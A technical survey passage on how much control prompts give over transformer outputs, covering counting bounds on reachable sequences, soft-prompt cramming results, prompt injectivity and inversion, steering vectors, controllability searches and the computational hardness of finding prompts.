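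The definition of an accessible sequence assumes greedy decoding, but this restriction matters less than it may seem. If a prompt makes a model sample a sequence with a probability above one half, each token in it must also have a probability above one half at its position. Each then has the highest score there, so greedy decoding produces the same sequence. An inaccessible sequence can therefore never have a sampling probability above 50%, as *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* points out. (The paper extends this to beam search, where it fails, because beam search can choose a sequence whose first token does not have the highest score.)

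### Counting prompts and outputs

The same paper derives a limit on output length from two quantities. The radius $r$ is the largest absolute value that an entry of a prompt vector can have. The precision $\varepsilon$ is the width of the intervals within which the model treats different values of an entry as equal. The argument then only requires counting:

1. Each entry has at most about $1 + 2r/\varepsilon$ distinguishable values.
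2. A prompt of $k$ vectors has $dk$ entries, so there are at most $(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^{dk}$ distinguishable prompts.
3. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so each of these prompts leads to one output.
4. With a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ there are $|\mathcal{V}|^n$ sequences of $n$ tokens. The accessible share is therefore at most

$$\frac{(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^{dk}}{|\mathcal{V}|^n} .$$

This ratio falls below 1, which means that some sequences are inaccessible, once

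$$n > k \cdot \frac{d\,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln|\mathcal{V}|} .$$

For Llama-3.2-1B, the paper gives $d = 2{,}048$, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and $r = 41.06$. It sets $\varepsilon = 2^{-10}$, the gap between 1 and the next larger number in 16-bit arithmetic. Each entry of a prompt vector then has about 84,000 distinguishable values, and the threshold is about 1,974 output tokens per prompt vector. Each token beyond the threshold divides the largest possible share of accessible sequences by 128,256, so practically all sequences are inaccessible just ten tokens past it.

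A simpler count gives nearly the same number. If each entry is stored in 16 bits, one vector contains $2{,}048 \times 16 = 32{,}768$ bits. A token from this vocabulary can carry up to 17 bits, so the vector can specify at most 1,931 arbitrary tokens. This count doesn't need $r$, which the paper measures on the model's final vectors even though the limit concerns prompt vectors. In the earlier count, doubling $r$ would add only about 121 tokens to the threshold, because $r$ appears only inside a logarithm.

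The limit also applies to sampling. The probabilities that one prompt assigns to all sequences of $n$ tokens add up to one. So if we take the highest probability that any prompt can give each sequence, the average of these values over all sequences is at most the same ratio as before.

Below the threshold, the count does not guarantee that a sequence is accessible, because many prompts may lead to the same output. Finding how long an output a prompt can force requires searching for prompts.

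### Searching for a prompt

The usual search procedure is called cramming:

1. Freeze the model and place $k$ trainable vectors before the target text.
2. At each position, give the model the correct preceding tokens and record the probability it assigns to the next one. Adjust only the prompt vectors to raise these probabilities.
3. Remove the target text and let the model generate $n$ tokens greedily from the prompt alone.
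4. Count a success only if all $n$ tokens match.

Successfully cramming a sequence proves that it is accessible, but a failure may only mean that the optimiser missed a working prompt. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* calls cramming an "exact test of accessibility", which would be true only if the optimiser always found a working prompt when one exists, and nobody has shown that it does.

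*Memory Tokens* (2025) uses a similar search with a single vector, stored as the embedding of a new token. Training stops when the output matches the target exactly or after a maximum number of iterations. The target includes the end-of-text marker, so the vector also has to make the model stop at the right place.

Step 2, known as teacher forcing, is easier for the model than step 3. If every token is correct under teacher forcing, greedy generation also produces the whole target, because the model's own output supplies the same preceding tokens. But after a single wrong token, greedy generation continues from text that differs from the target.

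### How much text fits into one vector

The method and its best-known result come from Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. With one trained vector placed before the text, Llama-3.1-8B correctly predicted at least 99% of the tokens in passages of 1,568 tokens. That threshold allows up to 15 wrong tokens, and they measured accuracy under teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens at each step. The result therefore does not prove that the model can generate a passage of this length without error from one vector. They tested only certain lengths, and the next one was 2,048 tokens.

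The natural texts came from PG-19, a collection of books from Project Gutenberg. For comparison, they also built texts from randomly chosen words.

| Model | Longest natural text (tokens) | Longest random text (tokens) | Information from the vector, natural text (bits) | Information from the vector, random text (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
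| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The last two columns show how much the vector reduces cross-entropy, which is the number of bits needed to specify the text to someone who already has the model's predictions. A model can guess much of an ordinary book from the preceding words, so each token of natural text takes fewer bits than a token of random text. For the Llama models, a vector supplies about the same number of bits for both kinds of text. Kuratov and colleagues found that a model reproduces a text perfectly if the text needs fewer bits than the vector can supply. Fan fiction published after October 2024 gave almost the same figures, so familiarity with the books does not explain the results.

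The vectors use only a small part of their storage, about 6.5% for Llama-3.2-1B (2,120 of 32,768 bits). Models with the same number of entries per vector also differ widely in how long a text can be forced. Among five models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters, the longest natural text ranged from 128 to 512 tokens, and for the larger Pythia-2.8B it was only 128. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that better pretraining lets a model use more of the available capacity.

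The amount of text that can be stored grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, nearly filling its 2,048-token context window. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 from a single vector. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce all of *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens, from 256 vectors. That would take about 469 tokens per vector, more than the 448 reached with 16 vectors, so the estimate looks somewhat optimistic.

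### How close the counting bound comes to measurements

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* repeated the search with a stricter criterion, an exact match under greedy decoding. It tested eleven models from the Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. The smallest had at most 270 million parameters and the largest had 3 billion. It used 20 targets for each combination of prompt length and target length, and ran each search for 3,000 optimisation steps. The targets were passages from PG-19 or strings of tokens drawn at random from part of the vocabulary.

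For a given number of prompt vectors, nearly all searches succeeded for outputs up to some length, and the success rate dropped quickly beyond it. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each set of results and read off the length at which half the searches succeed. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this length rose almost linearly as the prompt grew from one vector to five ($R^2 = 0.999$ for natural text and 0.995 for random strings). Random strings again had to be shorter than natural text. The paper notes that Fort saw a similar pattern in 2025 when an attacker controlled some of a model's internal activations.

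The slope of this line is the number of tokens that each additional vector can force. The paper reports the ratio of the theoretical slope to the measured slope. The theoretical slopes in the table are calculated from the formula and the paper's constants. The measured slopes for natural text are the theoretical slopes divided by the reported ratios.

| Model | Theoretical slope (tokens per vector) | Ratio to measured slope | Measured slope | Ratio after refinements |
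|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 836 | 9.2 | 90 | 6.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,100 | 9.8 | 112 | 6.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,234 | 7.8 | 288 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 1,003 | 14.1 | 71 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,630 | 20.4 | 80 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,974 | 14.3 | 138 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 513 | 11.5 | 45 | 8.8 |

The abstract describes the bound as tight up to a factor of less than 10. The original bound is that tight for three of the seven models, and the refined bound for five. It is still a good approximation for a formula that uses only four properties of a model.

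The refinements replace the single radius with the measured range of each entry and account for some tokens being much easier to produce than others. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one token scores highest in 81% of the space of final vectors, while most tokens score highest in only a tiny region. A sequence of such tokens is therefore harder to force than the simple count suggests. The paper estimates the share of the space for a whole sequence by multiplying its tokens' shares as if they were independent, and it measures those shares over final vectors, not prompts. The refined figures are therefore estimates, unlike the original count, which is proved under its stated assumptions.

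The ratios also compare a limit on arbitrary sequences with measurements on natural text, to which that limit does not strictly apply. Natural texts are a tiny fraction of all token sequences, so a model could in principle have a prompt for every plausible text even at lengths well beyond the threshold. If a token of ordinary prose takes about 4 bits, the 32,768 bits in one vector of Llama-3.2-1B would be enough to distinguish all plausible texts of about 8,000 tokens. For random strings, where the limit does apply, the measured slopes were lower, so the ratios would be larger than those in the table.

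Part of the gap probably comes from the search. The measured slope for Llama-3.2-1B in the table is 138 tokens per vector, but Kuratov and colleagues got 448 from the same model. The figures are not directly comparable, because they used a more lenient criterion and averaged over 16 vectors instead of fitting a slope. Still, a threefold difference on the same kind of text makes it risky to treat the measured slope as a property of the model alone.

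The sharp drop in success rates is compatible with the theorem, but it is also weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. The theorem predicts an exponential fall only beyond a threshold length, and the searches began to fail at about a tenth of that length, where the upper limit on the share of outputs that prompts can reach is still 100%.

### Remembering many input–output pairs

A similar count applies when one prompt has to serve many inputs. Suppose a prompt of $k$ vectors should make a transformer map $N$ given inputs of $m$ tokens each to $N$ target matrices, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ for each. (Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, not the numerical precision.) Let $r$ limit the size of prompts and targets, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which the model stretches differences between prompts. Meyer and colleagues prove a limit in roughly this way:

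1. Cover the space of prompts with balls of radius $\varepsilon/L$. This takes at most $(3Lr/\varepsilon)^{dk}$ balls.
2. Within one ball, all prompts give outputs within $\varepsilon$ of those for the prompt at its centre. Any targets that one of these prompts approximates are therefore within $2\varepsilon$ of the centre's outputs.
3. These targets take up at most a fraction $(2\varepsilon/r)^{dmN}$ of the target space. The published result has $3\varepsilon$ here, which is slightly more cautious.

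Multiplying the number of balls by this fraction limits the share of target lists that any prompt can approximate:

$$\left(\frac{3Lr}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dk} \left(\frac{3\varepsilon}{r}\right)^{dmN} .$$

The limit falls below 1 when

$$mN > k \cdot \frac{\ln(3Lr/\varepsilon)}{\ln(r/3\varepsilon)} .$$

The theorem as printed has only $N$ on the left, but its proof gives $mN$, which is stronger when outputs are longer than one token.

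For example, if the permitted error is 1% of $r$ and $L$ is one million, the fraction on the right is about 5.6, so a prompt of 20 vectors cannot serve most lists of 112 one-token outputs, or of 12 ten-token outputs. The fraction grows slowly with the stretching factor. With $L = 10^{264}$, the limit that Newhouse and colleagues needed to match an unconstrained model, it is only about 175. As the permitted error shrinks, the fraction approaches 1, which agrees with the limit for exact targets.

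This limit holds for any depth and any set of inputs, unlike the single-layer theorems from the same paper. However, it concerns the share of all possible targets that are reachable, so it doesn't determine whether a particular list is. It also means that soft prompts have a limited advantage over writing out the examples as text. For arbitrary targets, both the text and the soft prompt must grow in proportion to the number of examples, so if the model can reliably look up written examples, a soft prompt can be shorter only by a constant factor.

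Some datasets of $N$ examples require at least $N$ prompt vectors in a one-layer transformer with one head. Wang and colleagues compare this minimum with a LoRA update to the feed-forward block that memorises $N$ examples. To build the update, they pick a direction along which the $N$ columns after attention have different coordinates and sort the examples by this coordinate. They then set the thresholds of $N$ hidden units so that the first example activates only the first unit, the second example activates the first two, and so on. This lets them choose the units' output weights in order, with each weight correcting the next example without changing the outputs for earlier ones.

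The update can have rank $N$, so it is "low-rank" only if there are few examples. Its parameter count is about $(4N+1)d$ if the hidden layer is roughly as wide as the columns. In BERT-base the hidden layer is four times as wide, which raises the count to about $10Nd$. For 100 examples, this is 768,000 parameters instead of the 308,000 given earlier.

A LoRA update and a prompt that each have 76,800 trainable 16-bit numbers can each select at most $2^{1{,}228{,}800}$ different behaviours, so counting alone does not favour weight updates over prompts. Any advantage of one over the other must come from using more of this nominal capacity.

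### Prompts of unlimited length

The limits above grow with the length of the prompt. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* also claims that any transformer can generate only a fixed number of sequences, however long the prompt. This must mean a fixed number at each output length, because a model that repeats one word forever produces infinitely many sequences, one of each length.

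The proof describes a prompt by the share of its vectors that lie in each part of the space, ignoring their order and number. This loses no information relevant to attention without position information, since writing a prompt twice leaves every softmax average unchanged. Two such distributions are close in Wasserstein distance if moving little mass over short distances turns one into the other. The paper assumes that a transformer has finite precision, meaning that it gives the same output for all prompts whose distributions lie in a small enough region. Finitely many such regions cover all distributions, so the transformer can produce only finitely many outputs.

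With $q$ denoting the version of the Wasserstein distance, the resulting threshold is

$$n > \left(1 + \frac{4r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d} \frac{\ln\!\big(e + e\,(2r/\varepsilon)^q\big)}{\ln|\mathcal{V}|} .$$

For Gemma-3-270M, which has the smallest threshold of the seven models in the table, this is about $10^{2{,}972}$ tokens with $q = 1$. No physical computer could generate an output anywhere near this long. The number of accessible sequences is doubly exponential in $d$.

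The assumption is also much stronger than ordinary finite precision. Replacing one vector in a prompt of 22,000 moves only 1/22,000 of the distribution. Under the assumption, with Gemma's radius and the precision used above, this change would usually be too small to affect the model. Yet softmax attention can pick out a single token from a very long text. A token whose score is 20 higher than all the others gets as much attention as 485 million of them together. If scores are bounded, one token's share of attention goes to zero as the prompt grows, so some limit of this kind is plausible. But it would require a much smaller $\varepsilon$, which would raise the threshold even further.

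An appendix instead assumes that duplicating or deleting a small enough fraction $1/p$ of a prompt's tokens has no effect on the model. For text prompts in a model without position information, the simplest version of this argument gives a far lower threshold, about 196,000 tokens with Llama's vocabulary and $p = 1{,}000$. But the proof ignores token order, which real language models depend on heavily.

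Meyer and colleagues prove a similar absolute limit for input–output pairs and present it as the first formal proof that performance degrades in long contexts. Their proof is easier to defend because it uses the stretching factor $L$ instead of assuming that the model cannot distinguish nearby distributions. But the limit again takes effect only at an enormous number of pairs. The main factor in that number is $(2Lr)^d$, which is about $10^{852}$ for Gemma's dimensions even if $L$ is only 1, so the limit cannot explain why a model overlooks a fact in a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

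The paper on accessible sequences offers a copying experiment as evidence for the absolute limit. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on random strings of up to 50 tokens, each followed by a separator and a copy of the string. Training stopped when a model copied every 50-token string correctly, or after 10,000 steps. On longer strings, accuracy stayed near 100% up to a length that depended on the model and then fell abruptly.

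These failures occurred within the models' context windows, thousands of orders of magnitude below the theoretical threshold for Gemma. The limit for prompts of fixed length does not explain them either, because a copying prompt contains the whole target and grows with it. A more likely explanation is that the models learned a way of copying that works only slightly beyond the lengths they trained on. The editing assumption predicts copying failures, but the prediction is circular, because a model that cannot detect one duplicated token in a string of $p$ tokens cannot copy all such strings correctly.

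A failure to copy also shows only that one prompt did not work, and a sequence is inaccessible only if no prompt produces it. Testing whether the strings a model fails to copy are inaccessible would require searching for soft prompts that produce them. The cramming results suggest that many of these searches would succeed, since a few vectors can often force random strings much longer than 50 tokens.

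## When the prompt must be text

Someone typing into a chat window cannot enter the vectors that the cramming experiments found, because every vector in a text prompt must be the embedding of a vocabulary token. This restriction rules out nearly all exact hidden states (the columns inside the model), but far fewer outputs.

### Separate points instead of a continuum

Text prompts are countable even without a limit on their length, but a hidden state can take a continuum of values. For a given model and input, text prompts can therefore produce almost none of those values exactly. Soft prompts also miss many of them, but the states they reach can form a continuous set.

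A countable set of prompts could still produce states arbitrarily close to every possible state, just as the fractions are countable yet come arbitrarily close to every number. A limited context window makes the set of prompts finite, so every unreachable state is some positive distance from the nearest reachable one, but that distance may be tiny. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows more 160-token prompts than there are cells in a grid with ten steps along each of 768 coordinates, but we can't tell from the number of prompts whether the resulting states spread out over such a grid.

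Single tokens are easier to reach, because a region of final states leads to the same token. Falcon has about 4.3 billion two-token prompts for its 65,536 possible next tokens, so the number of prompts does not rule out any token.

For longer outputs, the number of possible text prompts becomes a limit. There are fewer prompts of at most $k$ tokens than sequences of $k+1$ tokens, so under greedy decoding some sequence of $k+1$ tokens cannot be produced by any prompt of at most $k$ tokens. For arbitrary sequences, each prompt token can therefore determine only about one output token. With soft prompts, the corresponding limit for Llama-3.2-1B was almost 2,000 output tokens per vector.

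The same restriction applies to any measurement of the output. Cheng and colleagues prove that after $n$ generated tokens, a score computed from the text can take at most $|\mathcal{V}|^n$ values, even if its scale is continuous. This limit doesn't apply to an average over many sampled outputs, because the average depends on the model's probabilities, which vary continuously. But the number of available prompts still limits how many different averages are possible.

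### Different prompts, different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from text prompts to hidden states is almost surely injective in models that generate text from left to right, meaning that, with probability one, any two different prompts lead to different states at their last positions. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context window, smooth components (GELU qualifies, ReLU does not), random initial weights from a continuous distribution, and any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

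Suppose a model had a single weight $w$, and two prompts led to the states $w^2$ and $3w - 2$. These coincide only at $w = 1$ and $w = 2$, and a random draw from a continuous distribution almost never gives exactly 1 or 2. The proof extends this idea to all the weights of a transformer:

1. The squared distance between two prompts' states is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero.
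2. One choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out "zero everywhere". If the last tokens differ, a network that merely passes on the embeddings separates them. If the difference comes earlier, a head at the last position can attend almost entirely to the first token that differs.
3. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that merge at least one pair also have volume zero.
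4. Outside a set of volume zero, a gradient descent step can stretch and bend regions of weight space but cannot flatten them. Training therefore has no chance of landing exactly on the weights that merge prompts.

Wang and colleagues' theorem about deep invertible transformers required strict limits on the weights to keep all continuous inputs apart. This theorem only has to separate a finite set of texts, so it doesn't need those limits.

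The theorem treats weights and states as exact real numbers. Von Strauss (2025) extends it to each layer separately in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, but points out that the proof doesn't cover clipping or low-precision training, which are both common in practice.

At finite precision, exact injectivity must fail for long prompts. In 16-bit arithmetic, the hidden state of Llama-3.2-1B at one position has too few bits to distinguish all texts of 1,932 tokens. The model accepts much longer prompts, so some prompts must share the same hidden state at the last position. A random sample of texts is extremely unlikely to contain such a pair.

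### Searching for collisions and recovering prompts

In the 2026 version of their paper, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position states of 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages and Python code, about 5 billion pairs for each model. They found no collisions in any model or layer. The smallest distance in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62, far above their collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. They then took the ten texts with the closest states and appended every vocabulary token to each. This gave about 343 billion pairs for Gemma-3-1B, again without a collision. (They report the same number for GPT-2 Small, but its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens is too small to produce that many pairs.)

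Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits caused no collisions either. Rounding the states is riskier, because nearby values can round to the same number. In LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions with 8-bit states but a modest number with 4-bit states, mostly in deeper layers. The pairs of prompts that were hardest to tell apart also moved closer together as the prompts got longer.

Injectivity means that a hidden state identifies its prompt. To recover the prompt, Nikolaou and colleagues introduced an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the states at every position of one layer:

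1. At the first position, run the model on candidate tokens until one of them produces the observed state.
2. Keep that token and test candidates for the second position in the same way.
3. Continue to the end of the text.

This works because each state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, the search takes at most about a million trials, compared with $10^{94}$ possible texts. SIPIT uses gradients to try promising candidates first. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. It tolerates errors in the observed states as long as they are less than half the smallest distance between two candidates. In principle, the last state alone also identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover it to future work.

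The word "invertible" in the paper's title applies only to states that some prompt produces. A map that sends 1, 2 and 3 to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 is injective, so one can recover the input from each of these outputs, but no input produces 0.3. Injectivity also restricts how an exact state can be reached, because at most one prompt produces it.

### States that steering produces

Adding a steering vector $v$ to a model's internal states can change its behaviour considerably. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no text prompt can put the model into the same steered states.

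At the layer where steering adds $v$, it changes the state from $x$ to $x + v$. Another prompt can produce this state only if $v$ is the difference between two reachable states. There are finitely many such differences, so a randomly drawn $v$ almost surely isn't one of them.

In practice, researchers usually compute $v$ by averaging the model's states over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and taking the difference, rather than drawing it at random. This vector depends on the same weights as the states that prompts produce, so Mishra and colleagues return to the real-analytic argument and show that the steered state matches one of those states with probability zero over the random initial weights. They require at least two prompts in each set because with only one, $v = r_a - r_b$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the two prompts' states. Adding $v$ to $r_b$ then gives $r_a$, which the first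 prompt produces without steering.

One can also choose $v$ to make a steered state match another prompt's state at one position, but a further theorem shows that the states almost surely differ again at the next position.

Mishra and colleagues also ran SIPIT on steered states from three models with 0.5 to about 1 billion parameters, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary states but found no match for the steered ones, even at the first position. Only one token can influence the state at that position, so the search there covers every possibility. However, the search does not rule out a prompt with extra text before the matching positions. When they chose the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, which produced unsteered behaviour.

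The theorems do not support Mishra and colleagues' conclusion that no real prompt exhibits steered behaviour. A random vector of length $10^{-9}$ also satisfies the first theorem, although adding it would almost never change an output token. Whether a prompt can reproduce steered behaviour depends on how close prompts can come to a steered state and which tokens the model emits from those nearby states. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness and the effect of rounding to future work. The inversion tests suggest that the steering vectors in use move states far from those of similar prompts, which is more informative than the absence of an exact match.

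### Early searches for text prompts

Text prompts look more capable in experiments on emitted tokens. In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues looked for prompts of up to ten tokens that make Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b continue a passage with a chosen next token. They took the passages from Wikipedia, placed each prompt before its passage and used greedy decoding. They started with one-token prompts and tried longer ones only when the shorter ones failed.

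| Target token | Result with at most ten prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The true next token | Over 97% reached in all three models |
| The 75 tokens the model considered most likely | At least 85% reached in all three models, 89% in Falcon-7b |
| Tokens drawn uniformly from the model's ranking | 46% reached in Falcon-7b |

The first row covers 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens. Falcon-7b's 97.16% success rate means that, in $k$-$\epsilon$ controllability, $\epsilon$ is at most 0.0284 for $k = 10$ on that dataset. Many of these targets were probably easy, since the model often already assigns a high probability to the true next token. The uniformly drawn targets are a harder test, and for them $\epsilon$ is at most 0.54.

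Among the uniformly drawn targets that the search reached, the required prompt lengths were spread evenly across the tokens' original likelihood ranking. Some prompts of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A low initial probability is therefore poor evidence that a token is out of reach. The 54% of targets that the search missed may still include many reachable tokens, and the Self-Attention Control Theorem cannot rule out any of them because it concerns vectors in one head.

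### Sampling ordinary requests

*GenCtrl* replaces the search for one special prompt with random sampling. Its user chooses a property of the output to measure, a distribution of requests and a distribution of starting texts. For one starting text, the method samples requests, runs the model and records the measured values. If there are $B$ possible values, $M$ samples are enough to find every value with a probability of at least $p$, with confidence $1-\delta$, when

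$$M \ge \max\!\left(B,\; \frac{\ln(B/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}\right).$$

All $M$ samples miss a given value of probability at least $p$ with probability at most $(1-p)^M$, so they miss at least one of $B$ such values with probability at most $B(1-p)^M$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ gives the second term. With 100 values and $p = \delta = 0.05$, the formula requires 149 samples, but 117 are enough because at most 20 different values can each have a probability of 5% or more.

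To estimate controllability, the method repeats this for many starting texts and keeps only the values it found for all of them. A value that fewer than 90% of starting texts can reach has less than a 0.3% chance of remaining after 57 such comparisons. The individual estimates must be very reliable, because if each of the 57 had only 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence for the whole procedure would drop to about 5%.

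Cheng and colleagues applied this to three small models from 2025, in dialogues of up to five turns. Their requests followed templates, such as one asking for a story with a stated percentage of formality. After each failure, the model received feedback on how far off it was. The table shows how much of the requested range was controllable from at least 90% of starting texts when the first request included five examples.

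| Property of the output | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Part | All | All |
| Average word length, from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Even or odd number | Part | All | Part |

Without examples, none of the models could cover the whole formality scale in five turns. When given feedback, they often overshot the requested value instead of settling on it. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 14 billion parameters, controlled more of the range, but even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for values chosen at random.

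A model can also cover the full range of outputs without obeying the request. One that produced even numbers when asked for odd ones, and vice versa, would be fully controllable in this sense. SmolLM3-3B, by contrast, had high average accuracy on the same task, but from some starting texts it did not produce both even and odd numbers.

These results are consistent with the high success rates in the 2023 searches, because Bhargava and colleagues allowed any string of tokens, including nonsense, while Cheng and colleagues sampled from fixed templates. A prompt that asks a model to repeat the number 7 would probably produce an odd number, but it is not in the sampled distribution. The guarantees hold only for the chosen requests, starting texts and measurement, so changing any of them requires a new estimate.

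### Deciding whether a prompt exists

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) studies how computationally hard it is to decide whether a suitable text prompt exists. The setting is a transformer and a list of queries with required answers, where the same prompt precedes every query. The prompt may have at most $C n^\rho$ tokens, where $n$ is the length of the longest answer and $C$ and $\rho$ are given constants. It succeeds if the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the required answer, stays below a given limit.

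Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete. One can check a proposed prompt quickly by running the model, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe no such method exists. The result holds even for a single query and answer, and also under greedy decoding.

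The proof translates 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a prompting problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

1. The vocabulary has one token for each variable and one for each clause.
2. The prompt represents a choice by frequency. With $N$ variables, a variable counts as true if its token makes up at least $1/N$ of the text, and as false if the token is missing or very rare.
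3. An attention layer averages over all the tokens, which gives the frequencies.
4. The required answer goes through the clauses one by one. The feed-forward block and the output layer give its next token a high score only if the current clause is true.
5. The limit on the loss is $\ln 2$, so the whole answer must have a probability of at least one half. This is possible only if every clause is true.

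Two choices, all true and all false, do not fit the construction, but one can check them directly.

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases as models, vocabularies and tasks grow, so it does not show that finding a prompt for a particular language model is hard. Searches on Falcon and Llama often succeeded. The consequences are more serious for proving that no prompt works. A working prompt is itself a short proof that one exists, but under the standard conjecture that NP differs from coNP, some cases with no working prompt have no short proof that none exists. This also applies to adversarial prompts, which people design to make a model misbehave, so we should not expect any method to certify their absence quickly for every transformer.

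### Short and long prompts

Yu and colleagues also prove that a prompt that is short relative to the answer, with $\rho < 1$, hardly changes the average loss per answer token once the answer is long enough. The vocabulary is finite and the weights are fixed, so attention scores are bounded. As the answer grows, the prompt's share of the attention at later positions therefore goes to zero, and the next-token scores approach those without a prompt.

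Short prompts can still be useful for long answers. The loss at each position assumes that the model has already produced the correct preceding tokens. A prompt that asks for an answer in French may matter only for the first few words, because the model can then continue in French from what it has written. The theorem implies that a short prompt cannot supply new information throughout an answer of unlimited length, which agrees with the count of prompts and outputs.

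A prompt can also be too long, leaving the query with little effect on the output. Yu and colleagues consider two queries with the same length and last token, and an answer longer than either. They show that for every transformer there is a prompt length, of the form $C n^\rho$ with $\rho > 1$, beyond which the two queries have almost the same loss for that answer. If a prompt that long makes the model give the answer for one query, it also makes the model give the same answer for the other.

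If $N$ such queries need $N$ different answers, the average loss is at least about $\ln N$. This is because the model assigns each answer nearly the same probability whichever query it receives, and these probabilities add up to at most one. For 100 queries, the loss is at least about 4.6, so the correct answer typically gets a probability of at most about 1%.

Both theorems guarantee that a threshold exists but do not calculate it for real models. The mixture identity shows how much it can depend on the attention scores in a single head:

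| Part of the text | Its share of attention, equal scores | Its share if its scores are higher by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompt, followed by 9,900 other tokens | 1% | 99.6% |
| 50-token query, after a 100,000-token prompt | 0.05% | 92% |

With the higher scores, the 100-token prompt would keep more than 1% of the attention until about 218 million other tokens had followed it. The thresholds may therefore lie far beyond any existing context window, and the theorems alone cannot explain why a model ignores an instruction or question in a long text.

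Yu and colleagues construct transformers that avoid both problems when the prompt's length is proportional to the answer's. They recommend such prompts in practice, but the constructions do not show that ordinary language models behave this way. If a proportional prompt has fewer tokens than the answer by a fixed factor, a counting argument again rules out some answers once they are long enough.

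Text prompts can do more when the transformer is designed for them, as with the universality results for soft prompts. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 construction by Qiu, Xu and colleagues in which text prompts make one fixed transformer carry out any computation. Yu and colleagues also build a transformer that, with a suitable prompt, can give any list of answers to queries known in advance, as long as the answers are of limited length. But they prove that for some sets of queries, no transformer can do this for answers of every length if the prompt's length can grow no faster than a fixed power of the answer's length.

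### How many examples a prompt needs

A prompt that works on the examples used to choose it may fail on new ones. Suppose someone selects a prompt of at most $k$ tokens using $N$ random examples, and counts an example as solved if its loss is below a fixed limit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of solved examples in the sample differs from the share in the whole population by at most

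$$\frac{\sqrt{8k \ln(|\mathcal{V}|+1)} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

This bound from Yu and colleagues holds for all prompts of that length at once, so it applies however the prompt is found. The number of examples required grows in proportion to the prompt's length. A prompt of ten tokens from Falcon's vocabulary requires about 96,000 examples for a difference of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

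Far fewer examples are enough by a simpler argument. For one fixed prompt, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a difference above 0.1 to $2e^{-0.02N}$. Multiplying this by the number of possible prompts, about $65{,}536^{10}$, and requiring the result to be at most 0.05 gives about 5,700 examples. The same argument for ten soft prompt vectors, each with 768 entries of 16 bits, gives about 4.3 million. These numbers are sufficient but may be much larger than necessary, so they do not prove that soft prompts need more data.

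Yu and colleagues also show that the proportional growth is unavoidable in the worst case. They construct a transformer and a population of examples in which every possible sample has its own prompt that solves that sample and almost nothing else. With Falcon's vocabulary, 388 tokens are enough for a prompt to fit 1,000 examples this way and still fail on at least 90% of the population.
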